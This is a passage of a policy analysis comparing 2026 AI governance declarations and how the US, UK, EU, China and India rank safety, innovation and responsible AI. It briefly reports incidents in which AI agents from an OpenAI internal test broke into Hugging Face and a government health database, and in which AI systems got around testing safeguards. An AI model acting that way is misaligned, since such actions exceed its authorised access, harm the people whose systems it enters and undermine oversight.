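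The security pillar does make safety a precondition, calling secure and robust AI "foundational" to trust and to getting the most benefit from the technology. But even here the purpose of safety is to make AI more useful, and no government committed to doing anything about it.

The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft that EU officials circulated on 10 February, before the leaders arrived, is nearly identical to the final version. Speeches at the summit are therefore poor evidence of what the declaration means, since nobody rewrote it in response to them.

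The United States, China, Russia and Britain all endorsed it, which is an achievement given that Washington and London had rejected the Paris statement a year earlier. Some of the platforms may also turn out to be useful. The Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools and benchmarks, could give a regulator in a small country test methods it could never have developed itself. But the obvious explanation for such wide support is that the text required nothing of anyone.

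In March The Elders, a group that included Nobel laureates and former presidents, took a very different approach in *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good*. They started from the duty of governments to protect their citizens and called the gap in AI governance a growing crisis. As the title suggests, they treated protection from AI as part of the public good, which makes safety one part of the broader public interest.

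### The Global Dialogue in July

The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva in July 2026. The General Assembly had created it for discussion, so it has no list of signatories to compare with New Delhi's. Its main contribution was to bring together the countries that attended. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), Guterres said that 111 of them had never taken part in any discussion on AI before.

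The Dialogue divided its subjects into strands. One dealt with safe and secure AI, and Finlay (2026), in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, later argued that governments already have a roadmap for the risks. Two civil-society coalitions, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, asked in their *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) for AI led by the Global South, with development based on rights and within the planet's environmental limits. Separate strands allow both discussions, but they don't require anyone to choose between the two groups' aims when both need the same money.

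OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face that same month. By September the diplomatic mood was very different.

### The Call for Control

On 21 September, Norway's prime minister and Finland's president published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a one-page appeal that other leaders could sign. The signatories make three requests and justify acting now by saying that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and broken into real systems.

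1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation, and give evaluators enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

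The third request is the most ambitious. If governments agreed that a model able to run a major cyberattack by itself had crossed a threshold, the institution could convene them without anyone having to persuade a reluctant host to hold a summit. But the leaders asked only for UN members to "explore" this.

In the first request, the leaders address mandatory testing to companies, but only governments can make testing mandatory for all competitors. The request to governments doesn't mention legislation, so a signatory could say it had kept its word without ever passing a testing law.

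Safety is clearly the main aim here, but the signatories want stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". This addresses an old worry among poorer countries that rich ones will use safety rules to keep powerful models for themselves. Kenya and South Africa were among the first signatories. The United States, China, India, Britain and France were not, but the list was open, so a missing name isn't necessarily a refusal.

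### The Security Council meeting

Two days later, France used its presidency of the UN Security Council to convene ministers on the risks of frontier AI. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes this as the Council's first meeting focused on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. The Council deals with threats to peace, so France had to show that AI belongs there. It argued that AI gives more people access to expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry that they could use for harm. On the same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

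Guterres told the meeting that the world can't afford "a race to the bottom on AI safety", according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026). The heads of the leading companies were at least as alarmed. The Jamaica Gleaner's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman as saying that "we could lose control of the future to AI", while Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that badly managed AI could endanger all of humanity. Their warnings are more credible in one way because they invite regulation of a technology their companies profit from, but they also advertise how powerful the products are.

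The United States held that governments may talk about AI but shouldn't govern it together. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A year earlier he had told the Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI, and had argued for relying on independent nations. There is a reasonable case for this position, since a world body might be slow, and rival states could use it to hold back American companies while ignoring its rules themselves. The United States does not reject all cooperation, however. The Center on International Cooperation reports a narrow agreement between Washington and Beijing on AI incidents, which the two governments can negotiate without giving the other 191 UN members a say.

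China, by contrast, has argued since 2023 that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI and that the UN should have a central role in governing it. In 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. There is a reasonable case for this position too, because most countries will have to live with models they didn't build, and the UN is the only place where they all have a seat. It also links safety to access, which appeals to governments that fear exclusion more than a rogue model.

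Both positions suit the countries that hold them. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, has the most to lose from outside control. China would gain the most from a forum where the Global South has a majority, and its companies supply many of the open-weight models that poorer countries can afford. Self-interest doesn't make either argument wrong, but it does suggest that better wording in a declaration won't change either government's mind.

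### The Paris Declaration

Macron brought governments and companies together on 9 November. They signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), which some of them also call the Paris Call. The declaration is much more detailed than the Call for Control and reverses the emphasis of the statement from the Paris summit 21 months earlier.

The declaration treats safety as a precondition for adoption. The signatories want to "lay the necessary foundations for safe adoption", and they support independent evaluation because it builds trust and so enables wider use. Nearly all of the text is about safety, but much of its argument for safety is about adoption. This argument is weaker than it looks because many people have adopted AI without waiting for these foundations, as the UN panel's figures on use show.

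Several of the commitments are specific. Developers promise to disclose known risks and to build in ways to shut down their models, even during training and internal use. The shutdown commitment is more relevant to the attack on Hugging Face than anything in the earlier declarations, since the agents came from a test inside OpenAI. Policy makers promise confidential channels for employees who want to report systemic risks. Both groups agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to set up a shared public repository.

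The Paris text is weaker on independent testing than the Call for Control. It commits developers to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing arrangements. A company that already lets in one evaluator a year, on its own terms, could carry on as before. The text is probably weaker because companies signed it, whereas only political leaders signed the Call. Commitments from the developers themselves have some value, but the text could include only what they were willing to accept.

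The signatories also commit to "strict compliance" with rigorous safety standards, but only those that national authorities establish or recognise. A developer in a country without such standards therefore has none to comply with.

Canada published a slightly different version. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as the areas that need urgent results. The Dutch version adds verification, which would mean checking what a company or country reports instead of trusting it. Verification is also one of the things an international institution would enable under the Call for Control. But the Dutch version mentions it only in the summary of the day's discussion, not among the commitments, so the difference has little practical effect.

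### The Bridgetown call

Two weeks later Barbados and the UN held their AI safety summit in Bridgetown. UN officials had not planned to negotiate a text there. Guterres instead brought a proposal for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, which countries could use to build their own safety institutions. His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, told reporters beforehand that "it's not a treaty, it's not regulation", according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

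The framework Guterres described would include common approaches to testing, clear safeguards, basic transparency, independent oversight of advanced models, and support so that every country can implement them. Xinhua reports that he asked governments to develop it within a year. He leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to do most of the persuading.

The summit also issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. The request Xinhua reports from it is for governments, companies, banks and foundations to invest more in AI in the Global South, which concerns capacity despite the title's reference to safety. Participants separately urged support for keeping frontier models under human control.

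Here, unlike at Bletchley, access is part of the case for safety. 谭 (2026) reports in *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* that Mottley told the summit safety and inclusion are inseparable, because a country that can't understand or regulate AI can't protect its people. In support, Gill said that high-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer-security incidents, while low-income countries have six. There are three or four times as many high-income countries, but that explains only a small part of the gap.

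In the Paris argument, safety was needed so that people would adopt AI, whereas in Mottley's Bridgetown argument, countries needed skills and equipment before they could be safe. A donor who accepts the Paris argument would pay for better tests of frontier models, and one who accepts Mottley's would pay for an incident team in a country that has none, though both could say they were funding AI safety.

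Participants summarized the summit differently. Finland had helped start the Call for Control, but its transport ministry described the summit as a plea for well-governed AI with more evenly shared benefits, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026). Guterres said that models must not develop faster than people's capacity to control them and that AI must reduce inequality. He did not say which should take priority if a safety rule delayed a useful model in poor countries.

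### Counting the signatures

News reports give different signatory counts for the same declaration, mostly because all three texts that governments signed in 2026 stayed open to new signatories.

| Text | Early count | Later counts |
|---|---|---|
| New Delhi declaration | 88 countries and organisations | 89, then 91 |
| Call for Control | 20 countries and the European Commission on 21 September | 21 countries the next day, 32 by 20 November, plus the Commission each time |
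| Paris Declaration | Six governments and ten companies in Canada's version, nine and nine in the Dutch one | 17 and ten by 20 November, 18 and 11 according to Macron on 23 November |

The New Delhi list of 89 consists of 87 countries, the EU and the UN's agricultural development fund, so headlines about "89 countries" are slightly wrong. For the Call, the Finnish president's office reported 22 leaders from 20 countries (*Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). That matches the list of names, which includes two leaders from Finland and the president of the European Commission. The figure of 21 countries comes from Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026), and the figure of 32 from Gill.

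The Dutch and Canadian lists of Paris signatories differ. Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain are only in the Dutch list, and the Japanese company Sakana AI is only in the Canadian one, which Canada described as still being updated. Together the two lists contain nine governments and ten companies. Eleven days later, Gill also gave the number of developers as ten, so the growth in between seems to have come from governments. Canada also names four civil-society signatories, which the other counts leave out.

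Which companies are missing matters more than the exact total. Neither opening list includes Google, Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer, and the American and Chinese governments did not sign at the start. allAfrica reports that Macron wants to make the principles a condition for market access. That could affect companies that never signed, since few would give up the European market, but it would require binding law rather than a declaration.

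### How far the emphasis moved

In outline, governments stressed safety in 2023, inclusion and growth from early 2025, and safety again from September 2026. The incidents of mid-2026 clearly had something to do with the return to safety, because the Call for Control refers to them. AI also became a much bigger subject at the UN in general. The Center on International Cooperation counts 128 of 194 speeches in the General Assembly's main debate that mentioned it, against five four years earlier. (Gill's figure is 135 leaders.)

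It is less clear that governments changed their priorities. Of the 20 countries that launched the Call for Control, 16 had endorsed the New Delhi declaration seven months before. They accepted a text that doesn't mention safety and then asked for mandatory testing. Some of them surely took the summer's break-ins seriously. But a foreign ministry may sign whatever a friendly host puts forward, and the hosts had different interests. India wanted a summit about development, while Norway and Finland wanted one danger on the UN's agenda.

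The number of signatures supports the more cynical reading to some extent. The New Delhi list, which requests no action, has 91 endorsements. The Call for Control, which requests testing and perhaps a new institution, had 32 countries after two months. The Paris Declaration, which contains the most detailed promises, had 18 governments after two weeks. The comparison isn't quite fair, because India had a whole summit to collect endorsements and the newer texts are still gaining them. If the Paris Declaration reaches 80 governments by next autumn without losing its commitments on shutdown and incident reports, the cynical reading will look much less plausible.

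The meaning of access also changed. In New Delhi it meant affordable computing power and connections, so that countries could build and use AI. The Call for Control specifically requests access to expertise and evaluation, so that countries can check AI. This second kind of access might enable a health ministry to reject a bad diagnostic tool without helping it obtain a good one. The Bridgetown participants asked for both kinds, which would give countries more but also cost more, and the UN fund that might pay for it doesn't exist yet.

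Responsible AI ranks lowest in these texts. The Bletchley signatories named fairness, bias and privacy before turning to frontier risks, but none of those words appears in the New Delhi declaration, the Call for Control or the Paris Declaration. The Paris text does have a section on accountability, but it calls for the law to make clear who is responsible for "large-scale damages", partly to give AI companies legal certainty. Harm to a single family, such as losing benefits because of a faulty score, would not count.

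The Council of Europe's AI treaty is not yet in force. Drafters may have thought that this treaty and the OECD and UNESCO principles made further declarations on responsible AI unnecessary, which would be sensible if many governments had ratified the treaty.

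## How five governments rank the aims

A government's choices at home about which laws to pass, whom to hire and what to postpone are better evidence of how it ranks the aims than the declarations it signs, since it can sign them all. Even at home, wording, legal force, spending and actual decisions often suggest different rankings.

### United States

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 pursued all three aims. Its eight principles listed safety and security first, then innovation, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI and international leadership. The order placed few requirements on companies. The main one was that developers training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and three days later made it national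 policy to sustain America's "global AI dominance".

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security. It supports some safety research and tests for national-security risks. It gives less support to responsible AI, and calls for the standards agency NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on AI risk. On the same day, Trump signed an order against "woke AI" that allows federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order is about bias, so in a sense it belongs to responsible AI, but its target is diversity policy. It applies only to federal purchasing, so it places no requirements on companies that don't sell to federal agencies.

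A month earlier, the Commerce Department had renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* lists three models, all Chinese, for which CAISI has published evaluations, one of them jointly with Britain's institute. Such evaluations can warn buyers about a risky model, but they also help its American competitors.

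The Wilson Center checked the plan's 103 recommendations in August 2026. It found that agencies had finished a public administrative task for seven and partly carried out 54, while 33 were impossible to verify. The largest sum it mentions is about $1.9 billion for electricity transmission, compared with $400 million for a network of automated laboratories and $50 million for retraining workers. The military is another priority. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), eight AI companies agreed in May to put their systems on its classified networks.

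Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), addresses frontier models directly. It allows developers to volunteer to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before their other trusted partners get it, and rules out any mandatory licence. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify based on their cyber abilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at designing biological viruses might not qualify.

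Industry had already won a concession on timing. A draft of the order proposed 90 days of access. PPC Land cites a consultant who says Trump delayed signing it after industry pushback, and Newsday reports that Trump was worried about weakening America's technological lead.

Yet on 12 June, ten days after he signed the weaker version, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Wilson Center describes the controls as a temporary limit on access for non-Americans, imposed after Anthropic's partners reported ways around the models' safeguards. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes them as ending the public's access altogether. Both descriptions could be true if Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones and so cut off everyone.

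Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and got permission for a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress, a think tank hostile to Trump, calls this licensing in all but name, which seems right on these facts. The White House finished its "voluntary" framework in August but hadn't published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

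The government's autumn task force, the Super Intelligence Force, also focuses mainly on security. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Its charter, adopted on 15 October, gives it until 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI. The force commissioned a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability", and discussed no new rules (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It is also to consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations (Fortune, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*).

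*AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that six companies signed a White House accord on 29 September. Trump calls it "morally binding". LaCasse reports that the companies have until 31 December to set up internal safety teams and arrange outside evaluation, but that the consequences of missing the deadline are unknown.

Congress may produce something firmer, but none of the eleven AI bills that had cleared committee reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals on frontier models, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

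- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before each release.
- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the loosest and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities. Most of it would take 18 months to start.

None of the three would override stronger state laws. That is a big change from a June draft by Trahan and a Republican colleague, which would have suspended state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). State rules on responsible AI have less support in Washington. The Justice Department has joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, as the law firm Pillsbury notes.

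### United Kingdom

British governments of both main parties have put growth first in their AI documents. The Conservatives' 2023 white paper promised a "pro-innovation approach" and left existing regulators to apply its principles. Labour's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 is mostly about computing power, data, skills and getting public services to use AI.

Britain has a strong institution for AI safety. When it founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the institute's planned work included harms to society such as bias. In February 2025, days after refusing to sign the Paris summit's statement, the government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said it would not be "deciding what counts as bias or discrimination", according to ORF Middle East. A new team would work with the Home Office on crimes such as using AI to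 make child abuse images.

Despite its new name, the institute has retreated little from frontier safety, and it still tests whether models can escape human control. It has retreated further from responsible AI. This division of work is defensible, since people who are good at testing models for cyberattacks have no special knowledge of equality law, but it works only if somebody else has the means to look for bias. The institute puts its own budget at about £66 million a year, while the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces discrimination law in every area of life, has had only about £17 million.

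The law has moved in the same direction. Britain has no general AI act and regulates AI mainly through privacy and equality law, and the Data (Use and Access) Act of 2025 loosened one of the main privacy rules. Previously, an organisation could let software alone make an important decision about someone only in a few situations, for example with the person's explicit consent. Now it generally can, unless the decision relies on sensitive data such as health records. The organisation must tell the person about the decision and let them contest it and have a human intervene. Lenders would gain much more freedom from the change than benefits offices, which often hold health data and so would still face the older limits on many decisions.

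In July 2024 the new Labour government promised to seek legislation for developers of the most powerful models, but it gave other aims priority and repeatedly put the legislation off. A parliamentary committee asked for an AI bill in September 2026. Business Quarter reported in December that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants international principles to come first.

Burnham hopes to secure those principles through the Manchester Compact, which the Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November 2026. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an agreement on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

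The Compact would put safety first and also provide for the public interest, but it is only a plan. The G20 normally decides by consensus, and its members include the United States, which opposes global governance of AI. If Burnham waits for the G20 to agree before he legislates, the United States will in effect help decide whether Britain gets its own safety law.

The Dumfries House Principles of early December 2026 show little about how British ministers rank the aims, though some accounts also treat them as British policy. LaCasse explains that they came out of a meeting King Charles held in Scotland and that they were drafted by the Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that organises conferences on British-American relations. The companies that signed undertake to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and to keep humans in control. Protecting the environment is one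 of the two main goals, which is unusual for a text about frontier developers. The principles show what companies are willing to sign, but it is unclear whether they bind anyone.

### European Union

The first article of the EU's AI Act lists the internal market and the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI before health, safety and fundamental rights. This order probably reflects the EU's legal powers more than its priorities. The EU's power to pass such an act comes mainly from its authority over the internal market, so the drafters had to start there.

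The EU's rules on responsible AI have much more legal force than those of the other four governments, at least on paper. But the most important of them, the duties for high-risk systems, have been delayed. They were due to apply to uses such as hiring and benefits from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products a year later. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the amendment came into force on 27 July, six days before the first duties would have started.

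The Commission defended the delay on practical grounds. The technical standards that companies would normally use to show compliance weren't ready, and some member states hadn't named the authorities that were supposed to enforce the rules. These are good reasons for some delay, since companies can't follow standards that don't exist yet. But critics, including many digital-rights groups, saw the amendment as part of a general retreat in the name of competitiveness.

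The delay could also exempt some systems permanently. The Act mostly exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. If a company starts selling hiring software in October 2026, the original timetable would have required the software to comply from its first day on sale. Under the new timetable, it may never have to comply if the company leaves the design alone, so some job applicants might never get the Act's protections. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, so a benefits office would get its protections late.

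A provider that exempts its own system from the high-risk duties has to enter it in a public database. The Commission wanted to drop this requirement, but the Parliament and the member states kept it, so outsiders will at least be able to see who has exempted themselves.

The amendment also banned AI-generated child sexual abuse material and "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nude ones. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced that month. It followed a scandal in January, when users of xAI's chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of real women and children on a large scale.

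The same amendment strengthened protection against nudification and delayed many other protections. Nudification was easier to target because its victims are visible, almost nobody defends it in public, and a ban needs no technical standards. By contrast, a hiring tool that ranks older applicants lower harms people who usually never find out, and fixing it requires many ordinary European businesses to spend time and money.

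The duties for general-purpose models stayed on schedule, and the Commission's power to fine the companies behind them began in August 2026 as planned. The EU is therefore enforcing its rules on frontier safety at least sixteen months before most of its rules on high-risk uses. The rules on the most capable models are politically easier to keep because they affect a handful of companies, most of them American, so the earlier enforcement does not necessarily mean that the EU cares more about catastrophes than about discrimination.

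The Commission had already announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw another responsible-AI measure, a proposed directive on AI liability, because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have made it easier for people to sue over harm from AI, for example by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence about a system.

Most of the money goes to industry. In the same month, the Commission launched InvestAI, which aims to mobilise €200 billion, including €20 billion for a few very large computing centres. Much of the total is private pledges. The AI Office's budget is tiny by comparison, though regulators cost less to run than data centres cost to build.

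### China

Chinese policy documents usually promise to coordinate "development and security". The word *anquan* means both safety and security, and it covers political stability as well as reliable software. A Chinese promise of "AI safety" can therefore refer to any of these.

The wording on development is more specific. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" plan, with targets for more than 70 percent of the country to use new AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. The plan has no comparable target for safety.

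The binding rules mostly concern content. The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines state power. They also prohibit discrimination and protect personal information, which in other countries would count as responsible AI. Companies whose publicly available services could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. It had registered 346 generative AI services by the end of March 2025.

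A Chinese technical standard from 2024 turns official values into a test. It lists 31 risks in five groups, starting with violations of core socialist values, followed by discrimination. A developer must keep at least 500 questions that its model should refuse to answer, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of them. The developer also needs 500 questions that the model should answer, including some on Chinese politics and history. The model may refuse no more than 5 percent of those, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot avoid politics altogether.

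These rules restrict what a model may say more tightly than any in Europe or America. But the standard doesn't require testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, and the Interim Measures don't apply to models a company uses only internally. An incident like OpenAI's in July would have fallen outside the Measures until it affected someone else's computers, when ordinary cybersecurity law would have applied.

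Since September 2025, companies have also had to give AI-generated content a label that people can notice and a hidden one in the file's data that identifies the company that produced the content. Platforms must look for the hidden label and mark posts as AI-generated, possibly AI-generated or suspected to be AI-generated, depending on the evidence. The labels protect people from deception and make it easier for the state to trace who produced a video.

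China's AI Safety Governance Framework covers frontier risks. Experts working under the country's internet regulator first published it in 2024 and revised it in September 2025. The second version has more on loss of human control and on models that spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The framework is guidance and carries no penalties. In February 2025, a group of Chinese universities and state institutes formed an association as the country's counterpart to foreign safety institutes, but it has published little about its funding or staff. A state-backed AI investment fund founded the month before had about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion).

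China's government has favored development in some conflicts between its aims and content control in others. The April 2023 draft of the Interim Measures required generated content to be "true and accurate", which no language model could guarantee. After companies and academics objected, officials changed the final version to require only effective measures to improve accuracy, and added the exemption for internal use. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 included a general AI law, but the 2025 plan no longer listed a draft. The regulator conceded much less on political content. Chinese companies were desperate to catch up with ChatGPT, and Baidu demonstrated its chatbot Ernie in March 2023. But it had to wait for government approval before opening Ernie to the general public at the end of August.

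China orders the aims differently abroad. The early points of its thirteen-point Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 are about innovation, industry, infrastructure and open cooperation, and safety is the tenth. Shared infrastructure appeals to many governments that would be hard to persuade to adopt "core socialist values".

A year later, China hosted another high-level meeting on AI governance in Shanghai, from 17 to 20 July 2026. The meeting produced a chair's statement, which People's Daily Online published on the opening day as *2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议主席声明* (2026), so most of the event can't have influenced it. Because a chair's statement gives the host's view and needs no signatures, it is better evidence of what China wants than of what its guests agreed to.

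### India

India is the only one of the five with a written rule for when its principles conflict. The India AI Governance Guidelines, which the technology ministry published in November 2025, contain seven principles called *sutras*. The first two are trust and putting people first. The third, "Innovation over Restraint", provides that, other things being equal, "responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint". Fairness, accountability and understandable design follow, and safety comes last, together with resilience and sustainability.

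The rule gives officials a default when they are unsure, but it is less decisive than it sounds. Other things are seldom equal, and a regulator who wanted to stop a dangerous product could argue that releasing it wasn't "responsible" innovation.

The guidelines create no new duties. They treat existing laws on information technology, privacy and consumer protection as enough for now, and recommend that the government fill gaps as they appear. They also recommend a national database of AI incidents.

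Like China, India has legislated fastest on content. Since February 2026, platforms have had to label AI-generated images, audio and video, and they have three hours to remove unlawful content after an official order, down from 36. After companies complained, the government dropped a draft requirement that the label cover at least a tenth of the image. Privacy law has moved more slowly. Parliament passed a data-protection act in 2023, but most of its duties start only in 2027, and the government can exempt its own agencies. A person wrongly refused benefits by a state system may find that the agency responsible is exempt.

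India's budget is unusually easy to read, because the IndiaAI Mission divided its money by purpose when the Cabinet approved it in March 2024:

| Purpose | Crore rupees (1 crore = 10 million) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 4,563 | 44.0% |
| Building Indian models | 1,971 | 19.0% |
| Finance for start-ups | 1,943 | 18.7% |
| Skills | 883 | 8.5% |
| Applications for social problems | 689 | 6.6% |
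| Data sets | 200 | 1.9% |
| Safe and trusted AI | 20 | 0.2% |
| Administration | 103 | 1.0% |

Safe and trusted AI was to get about $2.5 million over five years. That small share doesn't by itself prove neglect, because testing is much cheaper than buying computing power. But the absolute amount is also small. Britain's institute spends well over a hundred times as much each year.

This budget line also supports the IndiaAI Safety Institute, which the technology minister announced in January 2025. The institute is a network of universities and other partners rather than a single laboratory, and India isn't a member of the international network of institutes. Its early projects dealt with bias, privacy, explainability, algorithm audits and deepfakes. Much of this is responsible AI, and some of it is work that Kyle told Britain's institute not to do, so the two institutes do different work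 despite their similar names.

In March 2024, shortly after Google's chatbot Gemini angered ministers with an answer about Prime Minister Narendra Modi, India's technology ministry told companies to get permission before offering untested AI models to Indian users. Start-ups protested that this would ruin them. Two weeks later the ministry dropped the requirement and asked for warning labels on unreliable models instead. This reversal followed the principle in the sutra on innovation more than a year before the sutra appeared.

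### The five compared

| | Wording puts first | Strongest binding rules | Money and staff | What gave way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Innovation, then security | Few federal rules, but officials can use export controls | Energy, research, military use | 60 days of the proposed review period, then the open launch of two companies' models |
| United Kingdom | Growth | Privacy and equality law | Computing, and a large testing institute | The promised law on frontier models |
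| European Union | Single market and uptake | Bans, and duties for general-purpose models | Computing centres | High-risk duties, liability directive |
| China | Development and security together | Content, registration and labels | Industry | Strict accuracy rules, but also fast launches |
| India | Trust, with innovation over restraint | Labels and removal of content | Computing, models and start-ups | Permission for untested models |

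The evidence conflicts most in the United States. The June order suggested that the government had given up control over releases, but within a month officials were deciding when OpenAI could launch a model. The government evidently ranks security above innovation when a particular model alarms officials. But no published rule specifies what would trigger such a decision, and officials could use the same power to punish a company they dislike. The MONITOR Act would turn this practice into law, which might make American policy stricter and more predictable.

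Judging by staff numbers, frontier safety is a high priority in Britain, but it has little backing in law. If the AI Security Institute finds a dangerous model, ministers can only ask the developer to act. Some officials may prefer this, since developers might share less with a regulator. But a future government could cut the institute's budget in a single year, whereas repealing an act would take a vote in Parliament.

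Chinese and Indian policies are more consistent than they first look. China's international plan emphasises access and its domestic law emphasises content, but both let companies develop AI as fast as they can within political limits. India's first principle is trust, but it spends very little on trust, and its third principle, its budget and its retreat of March 2024 all favour innovation.

The EU's AI Act gives rights a prominent place and backs them with heavy fines, but lawmakers postponed the duties that would do most to protect people from unfair decisions. The standards may be finished by December 2027, and the duties may then start on time. If the standards aren't finished, companies will be able to make the same argument for another delay that worked in 2026.

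## What data from many countries show

The five governments just compared are richer or larger than most, so other countries may rank the aims differently. Two studies from 2026 cover many more countries. The larger one, the Global Index on Responsible AI, covers 135 countries and jurisdictions. The Global Center on AI Governance, a South African research organisation, released the index's second edition in Cape Town on 8 July 2026, according to Financial Nigeria's *Global index warns AI is advancing faster than govts can protect people*. Its evidence covers only November 2023 to September 2025, so it doesn't reflect the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which happened around the time of the release.

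### What a score means

*Global Index on Responsible AI Conceptual Framework and Methodology* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) describes how local researchers collected the index's data. They looked for AI laws, policies, strategies and guidelines, which the index calls "frameworks", and for anything governments had done to carry them out. They read the documents in the original languages and filled in standard questionnaires, which reviewers then checked. This produced 68,138 data points on 376 frameworks, 828 government activities and 615 activities by civil society groups.

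The index has five dimensions: inclusion and diversity, ethics and sustainability, labour and skills, trust and safety, and the government's own use of AI in public services. Together they contain 17 policy topics, such as children's rights and public procurement. On each topic, a country can earn up to 16 points for its frameworks and 6 for its activities. The final score also includes civil society's work on AI and general conditions in the country, such as the rule of law and cybersecurity, which come from existing datasets. With each part on a scale from 0 to 100, the formula is:

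score = (0.6 × AI policy + 0.1 × civil society + 0.3 × general conditions) × penalty

The penalty applies to governments that use AI in ways the researchers consider an unacceptable risk to human rights or democracy, such as mass facial recognition or social scoring. A country loses 4 percent of its score for one documented kind of use and 10 percent for four or more. The Netherlands scored 76.5 for policy, 57.9 for civil society and 85.2 for general conditions, which gave it 77.2 overall. It then lost 10 percent and finished fifth with 69.5. Without any penalties, it would have come first.

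Penalising governments for their own harmful uses of AI makes sense, but the penalty works only if somebody discovers those uses. Myanmar, which was under military rule, lost just 4 percent. Researchers can document misuse much more easily in the Netherlands, which has auditors, a free press and an algorithm register. Adams and colleagues acknowledge this bias in their report.

The average score is about 35 out of 100. Countries earn points for general conditions that have nothing to do with AI, which is one reason the average doesn't mean that people have 35 percent of the protection they need. Kosovo, for example, got zero for AI policy but 18.6 overall, slightly more than Tajikistan, which has some AI policy.

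The points for policy are also only a rough guide to how well people are protected. A binding policy document earns just one point more than a non-binding one of the same type, and the index counts activities regardless of their importance. A country that had the best possible binding law on a topic but had done nothing to carry it out would get 16 of the 22 points. A country with a non-binding strategy worth 13 points would get 19 if it had also held three training workshops, which earn two points each.

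Small differences in rank mean little, especially in the middle of the list. When Adeleke and colleagues recalculated the ranking with other reasonable methods, China's position, 42nd in the published list, ranged from 40th to 72nd.
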